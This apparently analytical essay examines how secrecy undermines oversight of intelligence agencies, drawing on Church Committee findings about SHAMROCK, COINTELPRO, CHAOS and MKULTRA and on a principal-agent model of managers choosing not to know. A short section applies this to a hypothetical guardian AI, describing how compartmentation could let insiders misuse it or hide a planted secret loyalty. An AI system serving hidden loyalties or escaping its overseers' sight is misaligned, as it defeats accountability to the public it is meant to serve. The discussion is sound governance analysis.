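# Secrecy and the long-run accountability of covert security institutions

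## Secret agencies, their overseers and the idea of a guardian AI

A covert security institution is a permanent public body that hides its operations, and often its rules and results, from the public. Intelligence agencies such as the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service are familiar examples. In a democracy, such a body ultimately works for the citizens, yet they are among the people it keeps secrets from. Governments have tried many remedies for this, including legislative committees with access to secrets, special courts and the eventual opening of files. They have done so especially since the mid-1970s, when the US Senate's Church Committee investigated the country's intelligence agencies.

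The record of these agencies also bears on the idea of a guardian AI, a highly capable AI system, not yet built, that would be charged with protecting humanity from catastrophe. If its operators ran it the way governments run intelligence agencies, overseers would again have to control something they could not see, and it would be far more powerful than those agencies.

### Why democracies keep secrets

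The basic case for secrecy is hard to dispute. An informant inside a hostile government may die if that government learns the informant's name, and an enemy that learns of an attack in advance can prepare for it. Even Aftergood, who had sued the CIA for its budget figures, accepts in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* (2013) that withholding such information, or the design details of advanced weapons, plainly serves security. In many other cases, he finds the benefit uncertain.

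In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) collects further arguments for secrecy. Officials who talk in private can weigh unpopular options and change their minds. Secrecy protects the personal data that governments hold. A blanket rule of silence may also cost less than judging each document separately, though this last argument looks weak given Aftergood's figure of $12.62 billion for what US government and industry spent on protecting classified information in fiscal year 2011. Pozen also gives arguments against secrecy. Secret policies face less criticism, so more of their mistakes go uncorrected. Officials use secrets to gain power over rivals, and secrecy makes the public suspicious.

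### Classification, compartmentation and deniability

Classification is the official marking of information so that only cleared people may see it. In the United States the rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system from within the National Archives, confirms in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the rules still applied in August 2026. An official may mark information "Confidential" if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, "Secret" if the damage would be serious, and "Top Secret" if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must also set a date or event for declassification, normally no more than 25 years away. The order forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law or to spare an agency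 embarrassment.

Aftergood points out that these limits leave classifiers with almost unlimited discretion, because the order defines "damage" simply as harm and "national security" as national defence or foreign relations. Classifiers must be able to describe the damage they expect, but they need not do so. In fiscal year 2011, US officials made over 127,000 original classification decisions and over 92 million decisions that carried existing secrets into new records.

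A security clearance alone gives a person access to few secrets. *Accountability and Intelligence* (Gaskarth 2020) cites an estimate from the intelligence historians Richard Aldrich and Christopher Moran that more than five million Americans hold clearances, and no government would show all its secrets to that many people. A cleared person must therefore also have a "need to know", meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the specific information for a lawful government task. So the branch that runs a secret programme also decides who needs to know about it, except where a statute requires it to report.

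Compartmentation takes the same idea further by dividing secret information so that even cleared people see only the part their work requires. Its strictest American form is the special access programme, which only a few senior officials may create and only a "reasonably small" number of people may enter. The agency head reviews each programme annually. ISOO's director has a right of access, but for the most sensitive programmes the agency head may restrict access to the director alone. Compartments limit what any one traitor can give away, but they also keep colleagues from combining what they know. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 criticised the agencies for having too many compartments.

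Plausible deniability hides who was responsible for a secret act, so that a superior can deny responsibility and be believed. The idea entered American policy in June 1948 with directive NSC 10/2, which the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* reproduces in part. Under the directive, the CIA had to plan operations so that outsiders would see no sign of US responsibility and, if they uncovered an operation, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". The drafters had foreign governments in mind, but the same arrangement can also shield a superior at home.

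### One programme, from approval to report

To see how these rules fit together, suppose officers at a US intelligence agency learn that a hostile state is buying missile parts through middlemen, and they propose to sell it faulty ones.

At first, a handful of officers know the idea in detail. They write a paper for their director, who takes it to a small group of senior officials from the White House and the Departments of State and Defense. This group learns the aim, cost and risks as the agency describes them, and may struggle to test that description. According to the State Department's historians, the CIA kept the initiative in the equivalent group under President Eisenhower because members from other departments often could not judge whether a project was feasible.

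The President then signs a "finding", a formal statement that the operation is important to national security, and informs Congress. Congress introduced this requirement in 1974, and it makes it harder for a President to deny all knowledge of an operation, at least to those who may read the finding. The President and a few legislators now know that the programme exists and what it is for, but probably not which company will sell the parts or which officers run it.

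Next, the Director of National Intelligence sets up a special access programme. An engineer learns how to make a part fail under heat, but not who will buy it. A second officer knows the buyer but not the defect. An accountant sees payments under a cover name. Only the programme's manager and perhaps two superiors can connect these facts.

A year later one of the hostile state's missiles explodes on the launch pad. The manager believes the parts caused it and reports this to the director, who includes a paragraph in a report to the legislators. Nobody outside the compartment can tell the legislators whether the explosion had another cause, or whether some of the parts went into a civilian aircraft. The public learns nothing, and the papers may stay classified for 25 years or, under an exemption, longer. The people with the most authority over the programme now know the least about it, and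 most of what they know comes from the people they are supposed to control.

### What secrecy takes from accountability

Accountability is a duty to report and justify one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), the source of this definition, describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must tell the forum what happened, answer its questions and justify the conduct. The forum then passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from criminal penalties to a ruined reputation. For Bovens the possibility of consequences is enough, so a forum that never punishes anyone may still hold people to account if it could punish them.

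This definition does not require publicity. Bovens argues that transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because an agency can publish documents without anyone in particular examining them. More importantly here, an agency can give an account to people inside what Gaskarth calls the "ring of secrecy", such as an inspector or a cleared committee, without telling the public. A secret institution can therefore be accountable in principle.

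Secrecy deprives overseers of information, and without it they have no basis for demanding justification or imposing consequences. Legislators who have never heard of the faulty missile parts cannot ask anyone to justify selling them. They keep their formal powers to cut the budget or force a resignation, but don't know they have a reason to use them. The loss is smaller, but not negligible, for people inside the ring of secrecy. Gaskarth observes that secrecy makes an account harder to check as well as harder to obtain, because few outside commentators have worked in the British agencies, and those who have are not free to compare the official version with their own experience.

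### Principals and agents

Economists and political scientists describe this difficulty in terms of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. When a car owner hires a mechanic, the owner is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. The mechanic knows better than the owner whether the brakes needed replacing. This gap in knowledge about what the agent did and what it achieved is called an information asymmetry.

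Democratic government links many such relationships together. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, analyses parliamentary government as a chain of delegation. A later book with the same title follows the chain through 17 West European countries, from voters to representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, from the cabinet to single ministers, and from ministers to civil servants. For a covert institution the chain runs, in simplified form, from citizens to legislature to executive to agency to officer. American voters also choose a President, so they delegate directly to both the legislature and the executive. Authority passes down the chain, and those who receive it should account for its use to those above them. Courts are outside the chain, since, as Bovens notes, a judge can hold an official to account without having delegated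 anything.

Agency theory distinguishes between adverse selection, which is choosing a bad agent, and moral hazard, which is an agent behaving badly when unobserved. Strøm judges that parliamentary systems may be well suited to dealing with adverse selection but are a less certain cure for moral hazard. That is a problem for the oversight of secret agencies, which normally operate unobserved. Citizens see evidence of an ordinary ministry's performance all the time, because they drive on its roads and wait in its offices, but they have no comparable contact with a sabotage programme.

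### Deep and shallow secrets

Some secrets damage this chain much more than others. A deep secret is one whose existence outsiders do not suspect, while a shallow secret is one they know someone is keeping from them. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew the distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties, and Pozen adapted it to governments, where the outsiders may include the legislature or another government department.

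Pozen's example of a deep secret is an imagined CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Nobody outside the agency except a few White House officials has any reason to suspect the plot, so no legislator or journalist asks about it.

The total of the US intelligence budget was for decades a shallow secret, because everyone knew that Congress voted the money but not how much. People could argue about publishing the number only because they knew it was being withheld. Aftergood traces the dispute from a 1976 Senate recommendation to publish it, through disclosures in 1997 and 1998 that followed a lawsuit, to a reversal in 1999, when the CIA's director swore that publishing the figure could damage national security and a court accepted this. The commission on the September 11 attacks revived the proposal in 2004, and official disclosure resumed in 2007.

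Secrets vary in depth, which Pozen measures by how many people know of a secret, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. The kinds of people matter as much as the number. A few Justice Department lawyers, whose first duty is to the law, might stop the assassination plot where fifty more CIA officers would not. Timing matters because people who learn of the plot the day after the killing cannot prevent it. Published rules about secrecy also make secrets shallower, but only up to a point, because citizens can learn from them roughly what sort of thing the government is hiding. During the Second World War, any American could have guessed that the government was developing weapons, but hardly any could have guessed at an atomic bomb.

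Pozen concludes that deep secrecy is much harder to defend than secrecy in general. Frank discussion does not require it. The Justices of the US Supreme Court deliberate in private, and everybody knows that they do. Deep secrecy adds surprise, which Pozen concedes has value. A hint that a covert operation exists may tell an adversary where to look, and an adversary can combine pieces of information that seem harmless individually. But that defence assumes that the people who keep the secret are the right people to decide which outcome is best. Deep secrecy may even make a secret less safe, because an insider who objects and finds nobody to complain to may go straight to a newspaper. Pozen's case rests mostly on reasoning of this kind, which he admits would be difficult to test because researchers can examine only the deep secrets that have come out.

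### The guardian AI and its principals

The guardian AI is a hypothetical machine whose task might be to prevent an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or the escape of another AI system from human control. It might monitor laboratories and computer networks and warn governments, or it might have authority to intervene by itself. It would also be an institution, with people to maintain it, rules about what it may do, and someone entitled to change those rules.

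A guardian AI would be meant to benefit humanity, but humanity as a whole cannot issue instructions, and it is unsettled who would issue them instead. The principal might be one national government, a group of states bound by a treaty, an international organisation, or the company that built the system. Under a treaty, the chain would run from citizens to their governments, then to a joint council, to a technical staff, and finally to the AI. The staff would also be agents, and they might be the only people in the chain who could see what the system was doing.

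Suppose this institution adopted the rules of an intelligence agency. It would classify the system's abilities, instructions and interventions. Compartmentation would separate the engineers who maintain the system from the officials who read its warnings, and perhaps a dozen people would understand the whole system. Those people would have exclusive access, meaning they could use an AI capability that others lack. They could use it for their own purposes while the council above them kept receiving reports they had written. Alternatively, someone might have built in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the system's declared purpose, and compartmentation would make it harder for honest staff to notice.

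In either case, the treaty, the council and the citizens' formal rights could remain in place. The question is whether classification and compartmentation would give control of a guardian AI to whoever holds its secrets. Whether such a system would need secrets at all is a separate question. The closest evidence comes from the intelligence agencies, which have worked under similar secrecy rules since the late 1940s.

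## How secret programmes outgrew their purposes: the Church Committee's findings

Much of what outsiders know about how American agencies behaved in their first three decades of secrecy comes from the Church Committee, a temporary committee of eleven senators that worked in 1975 and 1976. Its staff read the agencies' own papers, so its reports show how several secret programmes started small and grew much larger.

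### How the inquiry worked

In 1973 the Senate Watergate committee found that the executive branch had directed intelligence agencies to carry out constitutionally questionable domestic operations. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists for more than a decade. The next month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the investigating committee had to find out how far any federal agency had engaged in "illegal, improper, or unethical activities". Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, chaired the committee, and John Tower, a Texas Republican, was vice chairman.

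President Gerald Ford promised that the White House would cooperate. The committee's staff, 150 people at its peak, gained access to papers the public had never seen, among them the "Family Jewels", the CIA's internal account of its misdeeds since the Eisenhower years. The committee had a year to finish its work, later extended to sixteen months. It interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents. It held most hearings behind closed doors and presented a few cases to the public on television.

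In April 1976 the Church Committee published its final report in six books, with 96 recommendations. Book I deals with foreign and military intelligence and Book II with what domestic intelligence did to citizens' rights. The third book, *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, has thirteen studies of particular agencies and programmes. The other three books contain further staff reports and a study of the investigation into President Kennedy's assassination.

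The Church Committee got access more slowly than Ford's promise suggests, particularly at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* recounts how the staff learned about SHAMROCK, an operation in which telegraph companies gave the NSA copies of international telegrams. In May 1975 the staff found an allusion to it in papers from the Rockefeller Commission, which was examining the CIA's domestic activities for the President. NSA officials would not confirm it in June, and in July they offered to tell only Church and Tower. Newspapers printed parts of the story that summer, and the first detailed briefing followed in September. In November Church read an account of SHAMROCK into the public record over the NSA's objections. The following March, when the staff report was about to go to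 press, the committee learned that an NSA employee had been holding a file on the operation all along. In *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, the committee lawyer L. Britt Snider writes that only the staffers doing the work knew the whole story.

### A vague law and secret directives

In the National Security Act of 1947, Congress told the CIA to coordinate intelligence, to provide "services of common concern", and to perform "such other functions and duties" as the National Security Council might direct. The Council is the President's committee of senior officials for defence and foreign policy. The Church Committee's *The Foreign and Military Intelligence Operations of the United States*, the overview in Book I, points out that nothing in the Act explicitly allowed the CIA to collect intelligence or to intervene secretly in other countries. Successive presidents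 used the phrase "such other functions" to move the agency into espionage, covert action and paramilitary operations. Clark Clifford, who had helped write the Act, told the committee that its drafters had kept it general because it was the first law of its kind. Their one firm limit was to keep the CIA out of law enforcement and internal security.

The Council filled the gaps with secret directives, together known as the CIA's "secret charter". The NSA had even less basis in law. President Truman created it in 1952 by a Top Secret directive, and the government did not acknowledge its existence until 1957. The NSA's general counsel told the Church Committee that no statute controlled, limited or defined its interception work. Where the directives contained limits, the agency interpreted them itself. One directive excluded "unencrypted written communications" from the NSA's mission. This seemed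 to the committee's staff to rule out taking telegrams, but the NSA maintained that it referred to letters.

Officials tried once to make SHAMROCK lawful. In June 1948 the office of the Secretary of Defense asked Congress to relax the ban on disclosing private messages, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, though not unanimously. Congress could not have authorised the operation without a debate that might have revealed it, and the Secretary's representative then told the chairman that he did not want the whole matter aired on the Senate floor. The bill apparently went no further, and the operation continued for another 27 years.

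The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) based its domestic intelligence work on presidential orders that the committee called vague and conflicting. Attorney General Robert Jackson had warned in 1940 that there were no definite standards for judging what was "subversive", as there are for murder or larceny.

### From narrow targets to wide ones

The table lists five programmes that grew up under these arrangements. Its figures come from the NSA staff report and from Book II, the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The summary in Book II dates the start of SHAMROCK to 1947, while the staff report, which draws on Army letters from the time, dates it to August 1945.

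| Programme | Agency and years | What it did | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail opening | FBI, 1940–66; CIA, 1953–73 | Opened and photographed first-class letters | At least 130,000 letters (FBI) and nearly 250,000 (CIA); a CIA index of almost 1.5 million names |
| SHAMROCK | Army, then NSA, 1945–75 | Copied international telegrams | Analysts read about 150,000 a month in the last two or three years |
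| COINTELPRO | FBI, 1956–71 | Secretly disrupted political groups | Five kinds of group, from communists to student protesters |
| CHAOS | CIA, 1967–73 | Collected information on American dissidents | 300,000 people indexed; files on about 7,200 Americans and over 100 groups |
| Watch lists, from 1969 called MINARET | NSA, early 1960s–73 | Picked out messages by or about named people | About 1,200 Americans on the civil disturbance list after 1967 |

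SHAMROCK began as an attempt to keep the access that military censors had during the war, when they saw all international messages. In August 1945 the Army asked three companies for continued access to the telegrams of foreign governments. The companies' lawyers advised against it, but the executives agreed, provided the Attorney General would protect them. For years clerks sorted the telegrams by hand, and witnesses thought the volume had probably prevented anyone from selecting them by content. Then RCA Global, one of the companies, began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search the tapes electronically and pick out telegrams by the names of American citizens. The tapes thus allowed a programme aimed at foreign governments to follow individual Americans. The NSA never told the companies about this, and they did not ask.

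In the early 1960s other agencies occasionally asked the NSA to add Americans to its watch lists, chiefly to monitor travel to Cuba or to spot threats to the President. In October 1967 General William Yarborough of Army intelligence asked for any sign that foreign governments were influencing American "peace" and "Black Power" groups, a request that one senior NSA official remembered as unprecedented. The FBI went on to submit about 950 names. The MINARET charter of July 1969 covered Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", even if they had no foreign connection, although the NSA still drew only on international messages. The Secret Service, which protected the President and other officials, added people it did not consider a direct threat because they might attend demonstrations that could become dangerous. *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens* (Burr,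 2017) names the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy and the actor Donald Sutherland among those listed. The intercepted messages included one that mentioned a senator's wife and some about a peace concert.

The Rockefeller Commission's *Special Operations Group* records that CHAOS began in August 1967, after presidential requests to find out how far foreigners were influencing domestic dissent. The question was hard to settle because investigators who found no foreign influence could always suppose that they had not yet looked in the right place. The Church Committee found that FBI headquarters reasoned similarly about an adviser to Martin Luther King. When the local office concluded that the adviser was not a communist sympathiser, headquarters ordered it to keep investigating because there was no "substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist". The FBI also investigated the National Association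 for the Advancement of Colored People for more than 25 years, although an early report had found that it tended to avoid communist activities.

The CIA's mail opening grew under the guise of mail covers, which record only the outsides of envelopes. The heads of the postal service had agreed to mail covers, but according to the CIA's *Evolution of Surveillance Policies*, only one postal inspector, a former CIA officer, clearly knew that the agency was also opening the letters.

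The Church Committee found that the FBI started COINTELPRO in 1956 partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings that limited open action against dissidents. Its first target was the Communist Party. According to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, the FBI added the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan in 1964, black nationalist groups in 1967 and the student-led New Left in 1968. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists maintaining the existing social and political order among the programme's purposes, a purpose that could cover almost any movement for change.

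Under COINTELPRO, the FBI acted against people as well as watching them. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and falsely labelled members of violent groups as informants. They also told the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping that he would retaliate. From late 1963 until Martin Luther King Jr.'s death in 1968, the FBI tried to destroy him as a leader. The reason given in an FBI memorandum was that he might one day abandon non-violence. The FBI mailed him a recording from microphones in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers took as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself.

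### Political use

Tom Charles Huston, who coordinated a 1970 plan to expand illegal surveillance, told the senators how such work becomes political. He said officials start by watching the young person with a bomb, move on to the one with a picket sign, and end with the one with a bumper sticker for the opposing candidate.

The Church Committee found that government agencies handled political intelligence under every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's. Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of citizens who had sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Truman received the negotiating plans of labour unions. Under Kennedy, the FBI tapped the telephones of a congressional staff member and a Washington law firm. Lyndon Johnson requested checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election. Nixon's wiretaps gave him information about a Supreme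 Court justice. The CIA had intercepted a letter to Nixon himself during his 1968 campaign.

Political pressure also affected what the agencies reported. The FBI's intelligence division at first judged communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement an "obvious failure". The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, later told Congress that communist influence on the movement was "vitally important", though the facts had not changed significantly. Members of Congress had no files of their own to check his claim against.

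### Why nobody had to stop

None of these programmes had an end date, and no rule required anyone to renew them. In December 1947 Secretary of Defense James Forrestal assured the telegraph companies that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The companies sought assurance again in 1949. The Church Committee found no sign that they asked after that, because later managers assumed the arrangement had been valid when it began. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president since Truman had known of the arrangement.

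Even an explicit refusal did not always stop a programme. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI signed a paper for Nixon which correctly described mail opening as illegal, falsely stated that it had ceased, and proposed to resume it. Nixon agreed, then withdrew his approval five days later. The CIA opened letters throughout. Its officials knew this was illegal, but worried instead about the "flap potential", meaning the trouble it would cause if it came out.

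The NSA tightened the secrecy around its programme as the work moved further from the agency's normal mission. MINARET reports had no serial numbers and did not name the NSA as their source. The agency asked some recipients to destroy the reports or return them within two weeks, which it did not demand even for its most sensitive foreign intelligence. NSA officials said the rules protected their sources and the privacy of Americans. The committee accepted that sources were a concern, but concluded that the rules also hid the agency's part in work outside its regular mission. Lew Allen, the NSA's director from August 1973, testified that the rules had significantly reduced the value of the reports.

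Exposure, or fear of it, did much to end the programmes. The FBI formally closed COINTELPRO in 1971 under threat of publicity, after burglars took files from its office in Media, Pennsylvania. In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant for electronic surveillance of domestic organisations. When a criminal case then threatened to reveal the NSA's watch lists in open court, the government dropped the prosecution to keep them secret, and the NSA gave up the lists in the autumn of 1973. The NSA said it closed SHAMROCK in May 1975 because the programme no longer produced valuable intelligence and the risk of exposure had increased.

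One episode suggests that a clear law could have stopped some of this earlier. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to drug deals made from public telephones in New York. It decided it could not legally tap them, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits that carried the calls. The NSA brought in the CIA in the autumn of 1972. About three months later the CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, concluded that the monitoring was law enforcement, which the 1947 Act barred the CIA from doing, and the agency withdrew. The NSA had no charter to forbid the work and continued until June 1973. This is weak evidence, because the two agencies stopped within months of each other, the CIA's withdrawal prompted the NSA's review, and the same Act had not kept the CIA from running CHAOS.

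### What the committee concluded

In Book I the Church Committee lists six ways in which secrecy had damaged government:

- Officials had cited secrecy as a reason for not having clear legislation, and without legal boundaries they had violated the Constitution in secret.
- Secrecy had shielded the agencies from full accountability and supervision, both in the executive branch and in Congress.
- Covert action offered a shortcut around the democratic process, so governments used it too much.
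- By secretly using private institutions, the agencies had blurred the line between public and private action.
- Insulation from scrutiny had led to duplication, waste, inertia and ineffectiveness.
- The truth comes out in the end, so policies that depend on deniability damage the country's reputation and its citizens' trust.

The five programmes directly support the points about law and supervision, and the telegraph companies are a good example of the blurred line. The claim that the truth always comes out has weaker support, because the senators could not count the secrets that never surfaced.

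The findings on domestic intelligence in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* come under seven headings:

- Violating and ignoring the law
- The overbreadth of domestic intelligence activity
- Excessive use of intrusive techniques
- Using covert action to disrupt and discredit domestic groups
- Political abuse of intelligence information
- Inadequate controls on dissemination and retention
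- Deficiencies in control and accountability

The senators doubted that exposure alone would stop this from happening again and asked for legal standards and stronger oversight. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and a 1978 law required warrants for national security wiretaps. Tower acknowledged excesses but warned Congress against restraining the President unnecessarily.

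### How far the evidence reaches

The committee "found much that was good and proper" in American intelligence and called secrecy essential to most intelligence activities. FBI informants had warned of a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks. The FBI's files had helped to uncover a plot to assassinate a visiting head of state. Allen told the senators that NSA monitoring had prevented a major terrorist act in the United States. Some critics argued that the congressional inquiries were undermining the agencies' security.

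Governments can also abuse their power openly. The Church Committee recalled that in the Second World War the United States openly confined 120,000 Japanese Americans in camps, over the opposition of Hoover and military intelligence. The senators pointed out that people in the camps knew who had put them there and could go to court, whereas someone who lost a job because of an anonymous FBI letter might never suspect the government. On this argument, secrecy makes abuses harder to discover and end, which is consistent with how long the five programmes lasted. But the Cold War, urban riots and new technology belonged to the same period, and the inquiry could not separate their effects from those of secrecy.

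People also disagreed about who was to blame. During the inquiry Church likened the CIA to a "rogue elephant", suggesting it was out of control. Others held that the agency had done what presidents wanted, and a good deal of evidence supports them. The Rockefeller Commission found that presidents had directly or indirectly initiated or ordered some of the CIA's questionable activities, and the CIA set up CHAOS to answer a presidential question. In his testimony for the NSA (1975), Allen presented the watch lists as a response to other agencies' requirements. Yet the NSA added between 50 and 75 names of its own, and the CIA kept opening mail after Nixon withdrew his approval. The Church Committee concluded that the agencies had often committed excesses under pressure from above, and had occasionally started improper activities themselves and hidden them from their superiors. That seems a fair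 reading of the cases, although "often" and "occasionally" are impressions, not counts. In any case, presidential control would do little to protect citizens if the President wanted information about political opponents.

The Senate had asked the committee to investigate illegal, improper and unethical activities. Its staff could establish that abuses happened, how they worked and how long they lasted, but they couldn't say how common abuses were without a representative sample of all intelligence work, including routine, lawful work. The closest substitute was a study by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, covering 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974. It estimated that only 1.3 percent had led to prosecution and conviction, and that about 2 percent had given the FBI advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal.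 The FBI objected that the study concentrated on individuals and neglected groups, and the auditors replied that their sample of files on organisations supported the same conclusion. These figures measure how useful the investigations were, so they can't be used to estimate how many were abusive.

The committee may also have missed abuses, because the NSA had destroyed its watch-list material from before the autumn of 1969 and all its records on the drug programme. The Rockefeller Commission had examined the CIA's part in that programme a few months before the committee did, and had concluded that the CIA was not trying to collect information on Americans. The Church Committee's staff then found an internal CIA memorandum from November 1972 showing that the NSA had been giving the CIA the names and telephone numbers of US citizens.

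## Why superiors choose not to know

The telegraph companies that copied messages for the NSA never asked what the agency did with them. Senior officials inside a secret agency can also have good reasons not to ask what their staff are doing. Compartmentation makes it normal for them not to know, so when a scandal breaks they can plead ignorance and expect to be at least partly excused, whereas the same plea would sound like negligence in an ordinary ministry.

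*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky 2024) builds a principal–agent model around this excuse to explain why secretive agencies produced radical inventions, such as the reconnaissance satellite, when most research finds that openness helps people innovate. The model also explains some of the agencies' worst abuses.

### The model

The players are a researcher and her manager at the same agency. The researcher has an idea for a new device or technique. She moves first and can drop the idea, ask the manager to approve a pilot study, or run the pilot in secret. If she asks, he approves or refuses. After either kind of pilot, both see the results and he decides whether to put the idea into use. He can also use the idea untested. An open institution works the same way, except that the researcher cannot run a secret pilot.

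If the agency uses the idea, both players receive π, its true effect on the agency's goals, plus θ, any improvement that came from the pilot. Nobody knows π in advance, and it may be negative. Each step also carries a political penalty, such as the risk of prosecution or a ruined career. The penalty is k for the pilot and c for deployment. Whoever decides on a step bears its full penalty, while the other player bears only a fraction x of it. For a manager who knew nothing about the pilot, a lower x means people forgive him more, from full blame at 1 to no blame at 0.

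After a secret pilot followed by deployment, the payoffs are:

- Manager: π + θ − c − xk
- Researcher: π + θ − k − xc

After an open pilot, the manager has authorised both steps, so he receives π + θ − c − k and she receives π + θ − x(c + k). If he abandons the idea after a pilot, only the pilot's costs remain.

### A worked example

Suppose an idea has a 30 percent chance of being worth 18 to the agency and a 70 percent chance of doing harm worth 6. A pilot would reveal whether the idea is good or harmful, but would not improve it. The pilot has a political cost of 4, deployment has a cost of 6, and x is 0.25. These invented numbers are the same for both players.

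The manager will deploy the idea after a successful pilot, because 18 is more than 6, and abandon it after a failed one. Working backwards from there gives the following expected payoffs:

| Course of events | Researcher | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| She drops the idea | 0 | 0 |
| He approves an open pilot | 0.3 × (18 − 1.5) − 1 = 3.95 | 0.3 × (18 − 6) − 4 = −0.4 |
| She runs a secret pilot and he does not look | 0.3 × (18 − 1.5) − 4 = 0.95 | 0.3 × (18 − 6) − 1 = 2.6 |
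| She runs a secret pilot and he finds and stops it | −4 | 0 |

If she asks for permission to run the pilot, he refuses because he would expect to lose 0.4 by allowing it. He won't deploy the idea untested either, since it is worth 1.2 on average and deploying it lowers his payoff by 6. So asking gets her nothing, while a secret pilot is worth 0.95 to her. In equilibrium, where neither player can do better by acting differently, she runs the pilot in secret and he deploys the idea if it works.

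This is surprising because principal–agent theory usually explains hidden conduct by a conflict of aims, as when the mechanic hides what he did because he wants the owner's money. The researcher and the manager, however, want the same thing and dislike the same downsides. Secrecy helps them by dividing the blame, so that she takes most of it for the pilot and he takes most of it for deployment.

Now suppose the manager can inspect her work at any time, without effort or any chance of missing something. If he looks and finds the pilot, he can allow it only by taking full responsibility for it, so he stops it and gets 0. If he doesn't look, he expects 2.6, so he doesn't look, although he can guess why she never asked. Joseph and Poznansky call this "don't ask, don't tell", and it survives when the manager is unsure how controversial the pilot is. With the numbers above, she would ask openly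 about any pilot with a cost below 3.6, hide one between 3.6 and 4.95, and drop anything worse. He still wouldn't look, because his share of the cost of the worst pilot she might be hiding is about 1.2, well below the 3.6 he expects to gain from possibly deploying a success.

A manager who stays ignorant has to trust the researcher's report, and she may exaggerate results that only she has seen. If a pilot pointed to a benefit of 3, she would be tempted to exaggerate it, because deployment costs her 1.5 and him 6. To be honest about every possible result, she would have to mind the cost of deployment four times as much as he does. Joseph and Poznansky conclude that managers will look for "unscrupulous patriots", who care little about the ethics of the research but a great deal about whether the product would harm the country.

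The model predicts secret research when an idea is very promising but the pilot would be scandalous. It also predicts secret research when the pilot would be only mildly embarrassing but nobody can tell whether the idea will work. Joseph and Poznansky illustrate these cases with a programme of drug experiments and a spy satellite.

### MKULTRA

In the early 1950s CIA officials believed that the Soviet Union and China had learned to control people's minds. In April 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, approved MKULTRA, a programme of research into drugs and other ways of controlling behaviour. Richard Helms, a senior official in covert operations, had proposed it, and the chemist Sidney Gottlieb ran it. Dulles arranged for little information about the programme to reach him. According to Joseph and Poznansky, he exempted the first $300,000 from financial controls and told the bookkeepers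 to pay on the signatures of Gottlieb and the head of the technical staff.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) reprints the Church Committee's findings on the programme. The Church Committee found that waivers of normal controls had kept the agency's lawyers, auditors and inspector general from supervising the work properly, so the most controversial projects had weaker controls than routine ones. Compartmentation also excluded the CIA's own medical staff from the work.

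Dulles soon had a reason to look more closely at MKULTRA. In 1953 Gottlieb and his staff secretly gave LSD to colleagues at a work retreat. One of them, the Army scientist Frank Olson, fell to his death from a New York hotel window ten days later. Officials ruled the death a suicide, but members of his family have questioned that ruling. Dulles wrote to Gottlieb criticising his "poor judgment" in giving people the drug without their knowledge, but the letter was not a formal reprimand. One senior official had warned that a reprimand would damp the staff's "initiative and enthusiasm". The investigators did not examine the rest of MKULTRA.

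The tests on unsuspecting people went on. Records published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research group in Washington, describe safe houses in New York and San Francisco where George White, a federal narcotics agent, gave visitors LSD and other drugs without telling them. Gottlieb wrote that the work was too unorthodox for him to ask White for receipts. The CIA's inspector general examined Gottlieb's division in 1957 and missed these tests. In 1963 John Vance, a member of the inspector general's staff, learned of them during another inspection. According to the resulting report, only two people in the division fully understood the programme. The agency then halted the tests.

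Dulles's behaviour fits the model well. He chose Gottlieb, a man with few scruples, gave him money without asking for accounts, and did not investigate further after Olson's death. The same behaviour would also fit a director who knew roughly what was happening and accepted it, since he had learned from Olson's death that Gottlieb drugged people without their consent.

Helms fits the model less well. It predicts that a manager who learns the controversial details will stop the research, but the National Security Archive has a record of a 1963 meeting at which Helms argued for continuing the tests on unwitting subjects. Gottlieb also argued for continuing them. This fits poorly with Joseph and Poznansky's description of him as a patriot who gave up when the science failed, although he did eventually judge the drugs too unpredictable to be useful. The opponents at the meeting were the inspector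 general, a former inspector general and the CIA's deputy director.

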